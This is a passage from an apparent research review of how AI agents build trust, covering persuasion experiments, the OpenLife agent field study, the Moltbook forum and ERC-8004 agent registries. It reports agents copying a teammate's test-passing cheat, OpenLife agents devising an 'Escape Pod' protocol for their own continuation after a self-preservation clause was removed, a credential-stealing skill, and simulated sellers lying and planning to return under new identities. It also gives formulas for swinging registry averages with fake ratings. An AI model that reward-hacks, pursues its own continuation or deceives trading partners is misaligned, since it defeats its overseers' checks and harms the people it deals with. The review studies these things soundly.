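The partner used the same argument for each question whether or not the researchers had built trust first. Every trust-building method made the models easier to persuade, but the methods that most increased stated trust were not the ones that most increased trusting behaviour. The correlations between the questionnaire and the behavioural measures ranged from weak to strongly negative. For example, DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed, yet a friendly chat made it especially easy to persuade.

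These correlations compare 24 variations of the trust-building methods, not individual agents, so they don't show that an agent that reports more trust will act on less. The argument in the persuasion test always came from the friendly partner, so the test doesn't distinguish trust in that partner from a greater willingness to agree with anyone. Even so, the mismatch between reported trust and behaviour gives an overseer good reason to test behaviour instead of relying on a questionnaire.

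### A teammate's accepted cheat

Agents in a team can also learn from one another's finished work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects rule-breaking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments were preregistered, so their design and analysis were fixed in advance.

Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass them all only by cheating. The instructions forbade code that targeted particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

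Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' programs, which software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" if they didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The "accepted" label reported a test result, but many agents responded as if it gave permission. This made it an informal signal with a kind of authority, since it could outweigh a written rule that was still in the agents' instructions. Several comparisons support this reading:

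- When the instructions mentioned that the software accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.
- When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- After an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if its label was "accepted".

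Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid puts more weight on the label experiments. A test of Llama 3.1's internal activations also suggested that an accepted cheat resembled permission more than an unlabelled cheat did, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

Permission can't fully explain the copying, because most agents also copied a cheat that was labelled "rejected" in the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of 172 agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. They could find a working method in the record as well as a precedent. Leaving rejected work visible to a team may therefore teach its members how to break the rule.

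Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one committed cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. One agent in 256 is a smaller share than any critical mass measured in the naming-game experiments. The two results are only loosely comparable, because cheating offered a way to pass the tests, while a new name was no better than the old one, and because some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had.

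The habit of cheating carried over only weakly from one agent to the next. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

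The comparison with trust has limits because these agents were not relying on their teammates. An agent that copied a cheat could run the tests itself and see that the code passed. If the travel agent read in a shared log that another agent's payment to an unlicensed booking company had been "approved", it might treat the label as permission in the same way, but it would also have to trust the company to provide the room.

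The teammate's standing seems to have mattered less than the record. Agents copied a cheat more often when the record attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84) than to their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). But when lone agents saw a working cheat, attributing it to an accepted teammate made no difference. A chat message in which the cheater recommended its approach also made no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it).

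## Field observation: agents left to run on the open internet

Researchers can watch how agents left to run on the open internet handle trust problems that nobody planned, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides what the agents choose between. In a project called OpenLife, six agents devised a way to vouch for one another. Thousands of posts on Moltbook, a much larger forum for agents, mentioned a similar idea, but it is less clear who wrote them or whether anyone acted on them.

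### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports on six agents that ran for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a smaller Gemma model. None had an assigned task. They kept memories between sessions, posted on public websites, and talked to each other and to the researchers on Discord. They paid for every model call out of a budget, and the researchers treated running out of money as death.

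At first, strangers could steer the agents easily. One agent, liv, received an access key in an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who the sender was. Another, sami, built a small game largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment. Neither incident did serious harm, but afterwards the agents began to record a trust level for each contact in memory and to check whether promised results had really happened. The paper doesn't report how the agents set the trust levels or how often they consulted them.

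Each agent kept these records as shortcuts for its own use, but warnings spread further. When one agent exposed a marketplace for odd jobs as a scam, the others learned of it and did not have to find out for themselves.

### Proving that nobody is at the keyboard

The agents also worked on how to tell whether a peer was running by itself or a person was prompting a model and passing off the output as an agent's. The agent sami proposed a three-part "proof of life", and the others adopted it. Its weak points are fairly easy to identify. Masumori and colleagues consider the third part the hardest to forge, but they report no attempt to forge any of the parts.

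The first part is a credential that an agent earns by passing an authentication gateway's test unaided. It shows that whoever controlled the account could pass the test at that moment. A person could have an identical-looking credential after passing the test with a model's help, or after letting an agent pass it and then taking over the account.

The second part is a continuous record of the agent running on its own budget. This is harder to fake because a forger needs weeks of plausible activity and has to pay for it. But someone could run a real agent cheaply and step in only when it mattered, and the record would still be genuine. An agent that keeps its own record can also leave things out. Independent payment statements would be better evidence, though they would show only that the account kept spending money.

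The term "own budget" also overstates the agents' financial independence in OpenLife. No agent earned enough to survive, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. Over the whole period, the agents earned only $5, from a stranger who bought sami's book of essays.

The third part consists of signatures from established agents, which recognise the newcomer as a continuing peer by signing a hash of its memory. The hash is a short string computed from the memory files, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Suppose sami signs the hash of liv's memory on Monday, and liv moves to a new server on Tuesday. If the hash of the files on the new server matches the one sami signed, nobody has altered the memory since Monday.

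The signature can't show that the memory is true, that liv wrote it, or that nobody is steering liv now. It also goes out of date as soon as liv remembers something new. The peers must then judge by other means whether the new memory continues the old one.

A forger could run several Sybils that sign one another, steal an established agent's key, or behave well for a few weeks until a real member signs. Requiring signatures from agents with different owners would make the first method harder. The six OpenLife agents couldn't meet that requirement among themselves, because one research team ran them all and could change any of them. Six signatures from this group would therefore give an outsider little more assurance than one.

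The scheme shares its name and basic design with the human-built OpenPGP web of trust, which was almost certainly in the underlying models' training data. The agents added an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which the group must agree that a member's server has failed before an encrypted copy of that member may move elsewhere. The group's judgement could therefore decide whether an agent continued to run.

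Even a perfect proof of life would show only that an agent is autonomous. A booking agent that takes payments and never reserves a room could pass all three parts without human help. Agents that chose business partners this way would be treating autonomy as evidence of honesty.

### How much the researchers contributed

The OpenLife agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule and gives it text files describing its identity. Its standard instructions presented the agent as a personal assistant and included the words "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this clause and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. They also changed the labels in the agents' transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

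After these changes, the agents started many more activities without a prompt. The researchers think the new framing probably caused much of the increase, but say they can't separate its effect from the agents' own tendencies. The paper gives no date for the proof of life, so it's unclear whether it came before or after the changes.

The framing matters especially for this kind of trust practice, because an agent told that it is alive and will die when its money runs out has an obvious reason to work on proofs of life and mutual rescue. An agent whose instructions are about hotel bookings might never raise the subject. OpenLife is therefore weak evidence that ordinary commercial agents would build a web of trust, but better evidence that agents running on models from three companies can design and agree on one when their situation makes it relevant.

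That agreement probably came from talking, since the agents and the people around them exchanged about 10,500 Discord messages. The agent sami, which made the proposal, was also the one that others addressed most often. That position brought extra influence in the network simulations, but one group and one proposal are too few to show how much it helped sami and how much the idea succeeded on its merits.

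The researchers also did some of the building. They created accounts, repaired failures and added features, often at the agents' request, and a seventh agent applied code changes under human oversight. This makes the web of trust hard to classify as formal or informal, because no designer planned it as a way for the agents to check each other, but people who could have stopped it let it go ahead.

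The paper's most serious gap is that it does not count the decisions that the web of trust changed. It describes no case in which agents turned away a peer for lacking signatures or penalized anyone for dealing with an unsigned one. Without such cases, there is evidence of a shared signal with some written rules, but not yet of a shadow institution. The agents' logs might settle this if they show how each agent treated similar requests from signed and unsigned contacts.

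### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Most of its agents appear to have used OpenClaw. They regularly fetched an instruction file from the site and followed it step by step. To register an agent, its owner had to send the site one request, then confirm through an email and a post on X.

These checks left much doubt about who was an agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers at Wiz found the site's database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts were behind its claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post as any agent.

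In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) concluded that there were no bot farms, because nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent each. But 71% of those accounts had a default picture and no description. X accounts are easy to create, so one account per agent doesn't establish one person per agent, and a Sybil attacker (one person posing as many) would produce the same pattern.

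Li tried to separate people from agents by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 6 minutes, 12 hours, 24 minutes and 3.5 hours have the same average but give more than 1.

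Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1.0). The rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, which included claims of consciousness and an invented religion, began with a clearly autonomous account.

Irregular timing is weaker evidence of a human than these figures suggest. Holly Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection* that an agent may also act off schedule because another account mentioned it, a failed request ran again or its owner's laptop had been shut. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who counted comments as well as posts, classed 99 of the 100 busiest long-running accounts as irregular. The busiest account acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, so it was certainly automated.

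Li's main check on the method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, but those owners didn't necessarily write the posts. The true share of autonomous accounts is still unknown, and 15.3% is probably too low.

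The OpenLife agents were therefore working on a real problem. The second part of their proof, a continuous record of activity, resembles Li's timing test and shares a weakness, which is that a person can put almost anything on a regular schedule.

### A vouching chain that lost its own sources

According to a Moltbook post from 30 January, an agent had scanned 286 skills, which are add-on files that give agents new abilities, and found one disguised as a weather tool that stole login secrets. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces the post, which includes requests for signed skills, a list of what each skill may access, security scans by the community, and a record of who had written, audited and vouched for each skill. This record is called an isnad in the post, after the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge whether a saying is authentic.

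Holly Lewis traced the idea to an agent called AI-Noon, which explained it on the site on 29 January. Another agent, eudaemon_0, then popularised it. In eleven days, eudaemon_0 posted 6,224 comments, and 19% of the gaps between them were under a second, so a person can't have typed them all.

Even so, parts of the idea came from people. AI-Noon worked for a Muslim household, and its files included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. The other agent's regular job was to build its owner a security tool for use between agents. The idea may have spread without anyone directing it, but the two owners had set up agents that were unusually likely to produce and repeat it.

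Other accounts used the word in 4,618 posts and comments during the site's first twelve days. Of these, 69% named neither agent, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon. Naming an agent isn't quite the same as crediting it, but the practice, which was meant to preserve sources, evidently spread without a record of where it came from. An overseer who looked for the signal's origin by counting names would have wrongly picked eudaemon_0.

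These figures cover only what agents said. They don't show how many agents examined a chain before installing a skill, or rejected a skill because its chain was weak.

A false claim of endorsement on 4 February shows how vouching could fail. An account called SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had adopted its protocol. Six minutes later, eudaemon_0 denied this and told readers to check who had written a post before trusting it. The correction came quickly because eudaemon_0 was already monitoring the site for a regular bulletin. If readers had expected endorsements to be signed, they could have noticed the missing signature without waiting for a denial.

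The other exchange was about what happens if most agents on the site run on the same model. In a reply to AI-Noon, eudaemon_0 wrote that a chain whose narrators are all the same scholar gets longer without adding corroboration. Second opinions have the same weakness when the advisers make the same mistakes. Readers could rarely check whether agents shared a model, because according to Zerhoudi and colleagues only 1.5% of agents named one in their profiles. Of those that did, 89% named Claude.

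The word also appeared outside the forum. In March, Tom, an agent that Wikipedia had blocked from editing, quoted its own Moltbook comment about isnads on its blog.

### Complaints without penalties

Moltbook's agents objected when others broke the forum's customs. The best-documented case involves mbc-20, a scheme in which accounts posted short pieces of code to create tokens. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that these posts made up 57% of more than a million posts in the site's first month.

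Outside the communities devoted to such schemes, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood of token posts, and a language model classified 305 of them as complaints. Of the communities where these discussions took place, 30 had been invaded by token posts and 60 had not. At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the invaded communities and 30 of the others. The objectors seem to have been defending a standard for the whole site, although they could also have been repeating a popular grievance. Feng and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Manik and Wang, which found that posts telling agents to do something were more likely than others to receive warnings about unsafe behaviour.

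Feng and colleagues call this norm enforcement, but the complaints carried no penalty. Token posts reached 356,389 on 9 February alone. Agents could have downvoted unwelcome material, yet Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. A complaint could still work as a penalty if other agents then avoided the offender, but Feng and colleagues did not measure whether they did. Their results show that agents can state a shared rule in public, which is less than a shadow institution requires.

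The official reputation system was little help either. Moltbook gave each account a karma score, much as Reddit does, but the account with the most karma (about 235,000) had only four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a post's length and its upvotes. Length is a crude measure of quality, so this alone doesn't prove that votes were unrelated to quality. But 97.3% of comments received no upvotes at all, so an agent looking for a reliable commenter had very few votes to judge by.

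### Hubs that changed from day to day

Attention on Moltbook was extremely unequal from the start. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found prominent hubs about five days after launch. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured inequality over the first twelve days with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and 1 if one account has everything. It was 0.60 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. Accounts that joined early collected more upvotes, but they also had more time to collect them.

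Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no sign that a few accounts had become authorities on whom to trust. The most influential accounts on one day were often not the most influential on another. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 drew any comments, and only one drew valid references to accounts or posts.

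The lack of replies isn't very informative, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 60% of all posts received no comments. The replies that did come are more informative, because most named nobody. If the agents had shared a list of trusted accounts, the replies should have named some of them.

Researchers disagree about whether votes influenced what agents wrote. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. For 71% of the 9,214 agents, the later posts were less like the agent's description of itself, and the average similarity fell from 0.35 to 0.26. They interpret this as an effect of the upvotes.

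Li, Li and Zhou tested the effect of votes more directly. They took an agent's posts in batches of ten and checked whether the next batch moved towards the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones. On average it did neither, and the results looked much the same when they shuffled the scores at random. That comparison makes their test stronger than the one by Feng and colleagues, which had no equivalent. Feng and colleagues' own data also show agents drifting away from their descriptions during the first week in any case.

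Li, Li and Zhou also found that commenting on a post did not make an agent's next 20 posts more similar to that post. They conclude that agents interacted without influencing one another. Yet the word "isnad" spread to thousands of posts and comments in the same dataset. Both findings can be true because one borrowed term would hardly change the average meaning of 20 posts. A trust signal could be just as small. For example, a travel agent might start to favour booking agents called "stewards" without changing anything else it writes.

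Most agents on Moltbook had little chance to build trust through experience. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in only about 3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Of the accounts that had acted at least five times, 93% had stopped before the end of the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. The OpenLife agents, by contrast, dealt with the same few peers for weeks and kept records of them. Repeated contact may have allowed a web of trust to form there, though the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

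### Watching agents and testing them

Observation can reveal practices that no experimenter thought to test for, and a single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The choice experiments gave models a fixed set of sellers, sources or partners, so they couldn't have shown that agents would sign each other's memories. Field records also cover weeks instead of a few rounds, and they include real attackers, such as whoever sent liv the access key.

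Field observation is not enough to show why informal trust formed between agents or how often it would form again. OpenLife had only one group and, unlike the choice experiments, did not vary one cue at a time. On Moltbook, even the number of cases is uncertain, because some of the "agents" were people.

Changes to a platform's rules can partly fill the gap. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes, then compared behaviour before and after each. On 8 February, the site limited what a new agent could do in its first 24 hours, and average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. This hard limit would have worked whether or not the agents accepted the rule.

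Advice had much less effect. Agents mostly ignored suggestions to upvote good posts or stay on topic until the site made them explicit steps in the checklist that agents ran. If a platform added "check the author's karma" to its checklist, thousands of agents might start doing so within the hour, and a researcher studying the field data without having seen the checklist could mistake the instruction for an informal convention.

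On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a mathematical puzzle before a new post became visible. The share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16% over the following week. The puzzles evidently didn't keep spam out, but they may not have caused the increase, because the same update encouraged agents to follow other accounts more freely. An experimenter would have made one change at a time and left some agents on the old instructions.

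## Registry data: what the official channels record in practice

In the worked example of 1,000 booking agents, a travel agent had good reason to prefer a forum cue to a credential, because nearly every swindler held the credential too. Whether real agents face that situation depends on how informative their official channels are. ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. Its records are a good place to check because anyone can read them.

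### One agent, from registration to rating

Suppose a company wants other companies' travel agents to find its booking agent. It sends a transaction to the Identity Registry, pays a small fee and receives a token with a new number. The token can hold the address of a registration file, which gives the agent's name, description and services, including where to find its A2A card. The company can also leave the address blank and add it later.

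The company can transfer the token to someone else. Ratings attach to the number, so a new owner would inherit a good record without earning it.

After a booking, the travel agent can submit a rating to the Reputation Registry. A rating contains a number, up to two labels for what the number measures (such as "uptime") and an optional link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. Anyone can request the average rating from a list of reviewers they choose, but the registry doesn't calculate an official score.

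The third registry, for validation, is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as rerunning an agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ERC-8004 on three blockchains in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* and found no working validation registry on any of them. In practice, the official record contains what operators write about their own agents and what reviewers write about other people's agents.

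The rules on who may rate an agent have loosened. In the first draft, *ERC-8004* by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), an agent that accepted a task gave the client permission to rate it. A later draft from Ethereum kept this rule and limited scores to 0–100. The version now running drops both restrictions and accepts ratings from any address except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators.

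Under the permission rule, a dishonest booking agent could have given permission to invented customers and withheld it from real ones who seemed likely to complain. But the rule would have stopped strangers from rating agents they had never dealt with.

### Most registered agents offer no service

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations made on the three chains from launch, in late January and early February 2026, to 13 May.

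| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No address for a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

At those rates, roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had a valid file that listed a service. The paper's abstract describes these services as live, but the count includes any listed service, so the share that would answer a request may be lower.

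Much of the total comes from bulk registration. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of that chain's total. On BNB Smart Chain, operators mostly registered agents one at a time but reused text. A single description of an AI trading agent appears on 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain.

Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, so it was apparently registering agents for its users. Counting wallets can therefore make ownership look more concentrated than it is.

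The earliest registrations contained the least information. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) examined the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, which were all registered within 7.7 hours and belong to 394 wallets. About ten weeks later, 2,144 of these agents had an address for a registration file, but Liu could read the file at only 72 of those addresses.

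Agents have continued to be registered. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August. Their data come from a different source than Xiong and colleagues' May count and show fewer agents on Base, so the two totals can't be used to calculate growth. Most identities were on one blockchain and most ratings on another. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings.

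### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

A travel agent that found a booking agent with a service would next check its ratings. Xiong and colleagues list four conditions an average rating must meet to be reliable, and conclude that ERC-8004 meets none of them.

**The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.** Suppose a booking agent has 5 out of 5 for service, 100% for uptime and $1,600 in revenue. The registry accepts all three as numbers, and their average is 568. Selecting ratings with the same label helps only partly, because reviewers use labels differently. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings labelled "review" have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

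**A few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the score at will.** If an agent has n ratings that average m, an attacker can change the average to any target t with a single rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0, and the registry would accept it, because the only limit on a rating's size is 10^38.

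A cautious travel agent could ignore ratings outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker would then need to submit several ratings of 100, and the number required is

n(t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. On each of the three chains, the median agent needed one such rating to reach 90. Using the median rating instead of the average would be much safer, since an attacker would have to supply about half of all the ratings to control it.

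**Each rating must reflect a real transaction.** On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings had no proof of payment and no link to a task. Reviewers might still have been real customers who didn't attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment records on Base for transfers of the kind used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services in digital dollars. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent one to anyone. The search would miss customers who paid in some other way.

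**A fake rating must cost more than it can gain.** The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee. This comparison is loose, because past income doesn't show what a fake rating would bring in. But the fee would hardly matter if a fake rating won the booking agent in Lisbon one 600-euro payment.

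A top rating therefore costs a swindler no more than it costs an honest agent, so in Spence's model it would carry no information.

### How the Sybil test works, and how it could be wrong

Cheap ratings could still be informative if few people faked them. To estimate how many did, Xiong and colleagues traced the reviewers' funding, since a new blockchain address normally needs money for fees before it can submit anything. They looked up which address had first funded each reviewer, then which address had first funded that one, and so on. The test flags two reviewers as Sybils if their funding traces back to the same source.

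| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three chains, about 82% of rated agents would lose all their ratings. The paper reports no error rate for the test, which could produce both false positives and false negatives.

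Treating reviewers with the same funder as one person could flag innocent reviewers. Many people get their first digital currency from an exchange, and an exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but they don't describe excluding exchanges' ordinary accounts. A platform that pays its users' first fees would also make those users look like one person.

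Checking for shared funding sources could also miss false reviewers, because an operator can fund each one from a different source or through a smart contract. The researchers traced contract payments separately and found an operator on Base who had funded 80 reviewer addresses through a contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more.

On Base, the test flagged 92.6% of ratings that declared a payment proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs mean little, because a reviewer can write anything in that field. But they also found 669 ratings whose payment codes matched real payments, nearly all made to one shared escrow account. Some of these reviewers may have been paying their own agents or copying other people's codes, but the test may also have flagged real customers.

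Removing flagged reviewers' ratings had opposite effects on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, the median affected score fell by 11 points, as one would expect if the reviewers had been inflating scores. On BNB Smart Chain, it rose by 9 points. (Both figures leave out agents that lost all their ratings.) One group of 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of them were exactly 70. These ratings were almost certainly automated, but a score of 70 is an odd way to promote an agent, and the group might have been running some kind of automated testing service. The evidence of coordination is therefore stronger than the evidence of fraud.

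The ratings would look uninformative even without the Sybil test. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no address for a registration file at the end of the period, so customers could not use the registry to find out what these agents did or how to reach them. It is very unlikely that all their ratings came from satisfied users.

*AgentValve* (2026) concludes from these findings that a buyer agent can lose any amount if it decides to pay based directly on a public score, because nothing in the reputation system limits how much it puts at risk. It proposes capping the total credit that honest agents extend to any part of a trust network, so that a swindler would not be able to take more by creating more false identities there.

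### Are new registries always this messy?

A defender of ERC-8004 could reply that the audit covers only the standard's first fifteen weeks. Speculators often rush into new blockchain projects, and people reserve names before they have anything to offer, as they do with web domains. A minority of identities are also active. In August, 20,922 identities listed a service using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to such identities and found that 445 had sent at least one transaction since January.

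The reply is only partly convincing for identities. Few owners filled in their empty registrations later, though many should have if these were mostly reserved names. Among agents whose owners added a file address after registering, 92% on Ethereum, 93% on BNB Smart Chain and 84% on Base received it within a day. Slower projects may need longer than the fifteen weeks covered by the data to launch.

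The main problems with the ratings come from the registry's rules, so time and more honest ratings wouldn't fix them. One extreme rating could still move the average, and raters still wouldn't have to attach proof of payment. Somebody would have to change the registry or build a better score on top of it.

Ethereum's ERC-8004 draft warns that an average taken over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks and leaves more complex scoring to outside services, so it did not promise a reliable average. One outside service, Helixa, already ignores the raw average and publishes its own score for agents on Base. But a travel agent that relies on an outside service has to decide whether to trust that service without help from the registry.

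None of these studies includes figures for another registry at the same age, so the comparison with other new registries is untested. A second, later audit using the same methods would be more useful. If the problem is that the registry is new, the share of agents with a service and the share of ratings with evidence should both have risen by then.

### An empty registry does not prove informal trust

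The ERC-8004 data support the premise that an official channel can provide very little information about whom to trust, but they do not show that agents turned to informal signals in response. None of these studies observed an agent reading a rating, or failing to find one, and then deciding whom to pay. Xiong and colleagues explicitly leave open whether manipulated scores changed any outcome.

Agents could be managing without either kind of signal. Their developers may have given them a fixed list of partners, which is a sanctioned channel that doesn't use the registry. Or the agents may accept the risk because the sums are tiny. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. At that price, trying an unknown seller can cost less than investigating it. The payers weren't necessarily registered agents, but the figures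 suggest that payments in this market have rarely been as large as a 600-euro hotel booking.

Informal cues are a plausible third answer, since agents in the choice experiments responded strongly to names and unverified praise. To find out which answer is right, a researcher would need records of what each agent looked at before it paid.

### Making false claims expensive

A registry would be more useful if lying in it had consequences. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, sellers chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality products and which quality to advertise. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, then gave the seller a thumbs up or down.

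In one version of the market, these ratings were the only protection. In the other, a seller could also attach a warrant, a sum of money staked on the truth of the advertisement. This is a form of the stake model of trust. The stake was $8 for a product advertised as high-quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the stake if the claim was false.

| What happens | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
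|---|---|---|
| High-quality product sold as high-quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low-quality product sold as low-quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low-quality product sold as high-quality | $6 | −$4 |
| The same false claim with a warrant, and the buyer challenges it | −$2 | $3 |

Without a warrant, cheating is the most profitable choice. With a warrant, a cheat earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars per sale, where p is the share of false claims that buyers challenge. This is less than the $4 an honest seller earns whenever buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

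With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales per run were false. With both ratings and warrants, the average was 14.0 out of 462, so the share of false sales fell from about 13% to 3%. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third and buyers' total gain nearly doubled. There were only five runs of each version, and the number of false sales varied a good deal between runs.

However, the experiment was a weak test of reputation. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on sale, so no seller lost a customer over a bad rating. In a real market, a travel agent could refuse to deal with a badly rated booking agent.

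The payoffs don't fully explain the sellers' behaviour either. With ratings alone, a seller interested only in profit would have cheated every time, yet most sales were honest. In the market with warrants, such a seller would have left the warrant off its false claims, since buyers bought those products anyway. The GPT-4o sellers may also have been responding to how the rules were described to them. Other models might respond differently.

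In a second set of experiments, sellers could now message one another, and the researchers planted messages about financial pressure. Surprisingly, markets with only ratings averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 false sales per run, fewer than the market with warrants had in the first set. Adding warrants reduced false sales to zero when the messages were about higher platform fees, and to 1.0 when they were about debt. With messages about a price war, the averages were 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, but the runs varied too much for this to be a clear difference.

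Lei and colleagues also asked sellers about their plans. In the market with only ratings, about 63% indicated that they intended to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. ERC-8004 would make this easy, because a new identity costs only a transaction fee. A staked warrant is harder to escape because the seller has already put up the money.

Warrants work only if someone can establish the truth. In the simulation, a $1 challenge always revealed the truth. A traveller can easily prove that a hotel doesn't exist, but would struggle to prove that the staff were rude.

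*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related mechanism for real agents. The client's payment goes into escrow, and only a named evaluator can mark the submitted work as completed. If the evaluator rejects the work, the provider doesn't get paid. At the simulation's prices, a seller caught cheating would lose the $2 it spent on the product, as it would under a warrant. But the travel agent would have to trust the evaluator, and could choose one for a reason as informal as a familiar name.

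### Identity schemes outside the blockchain

Other official channels are meant to identify agents rather than assess how well they behave. They were still at an early stage in late 2026 and offer much less data than ERC-8004.

The Agent Name Service is an open specification that links an agent to a web domain. According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, another agent can check that the name belongs to a particular domain, that the registration is current and that the agent holds the right cryptographic key. Registrations appear in a public log, which should make it harder to change a registration unnoticed. The specifications are still drafts, but developers can already run a working version.

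The scheme certifies only identity. Each application determines what the other agent may do. The scheme would have confirmed that the fraudulent booking company in Lisbon controlled its own domain. The project's home page gives no figures for how many agents have registered or how often others check them.

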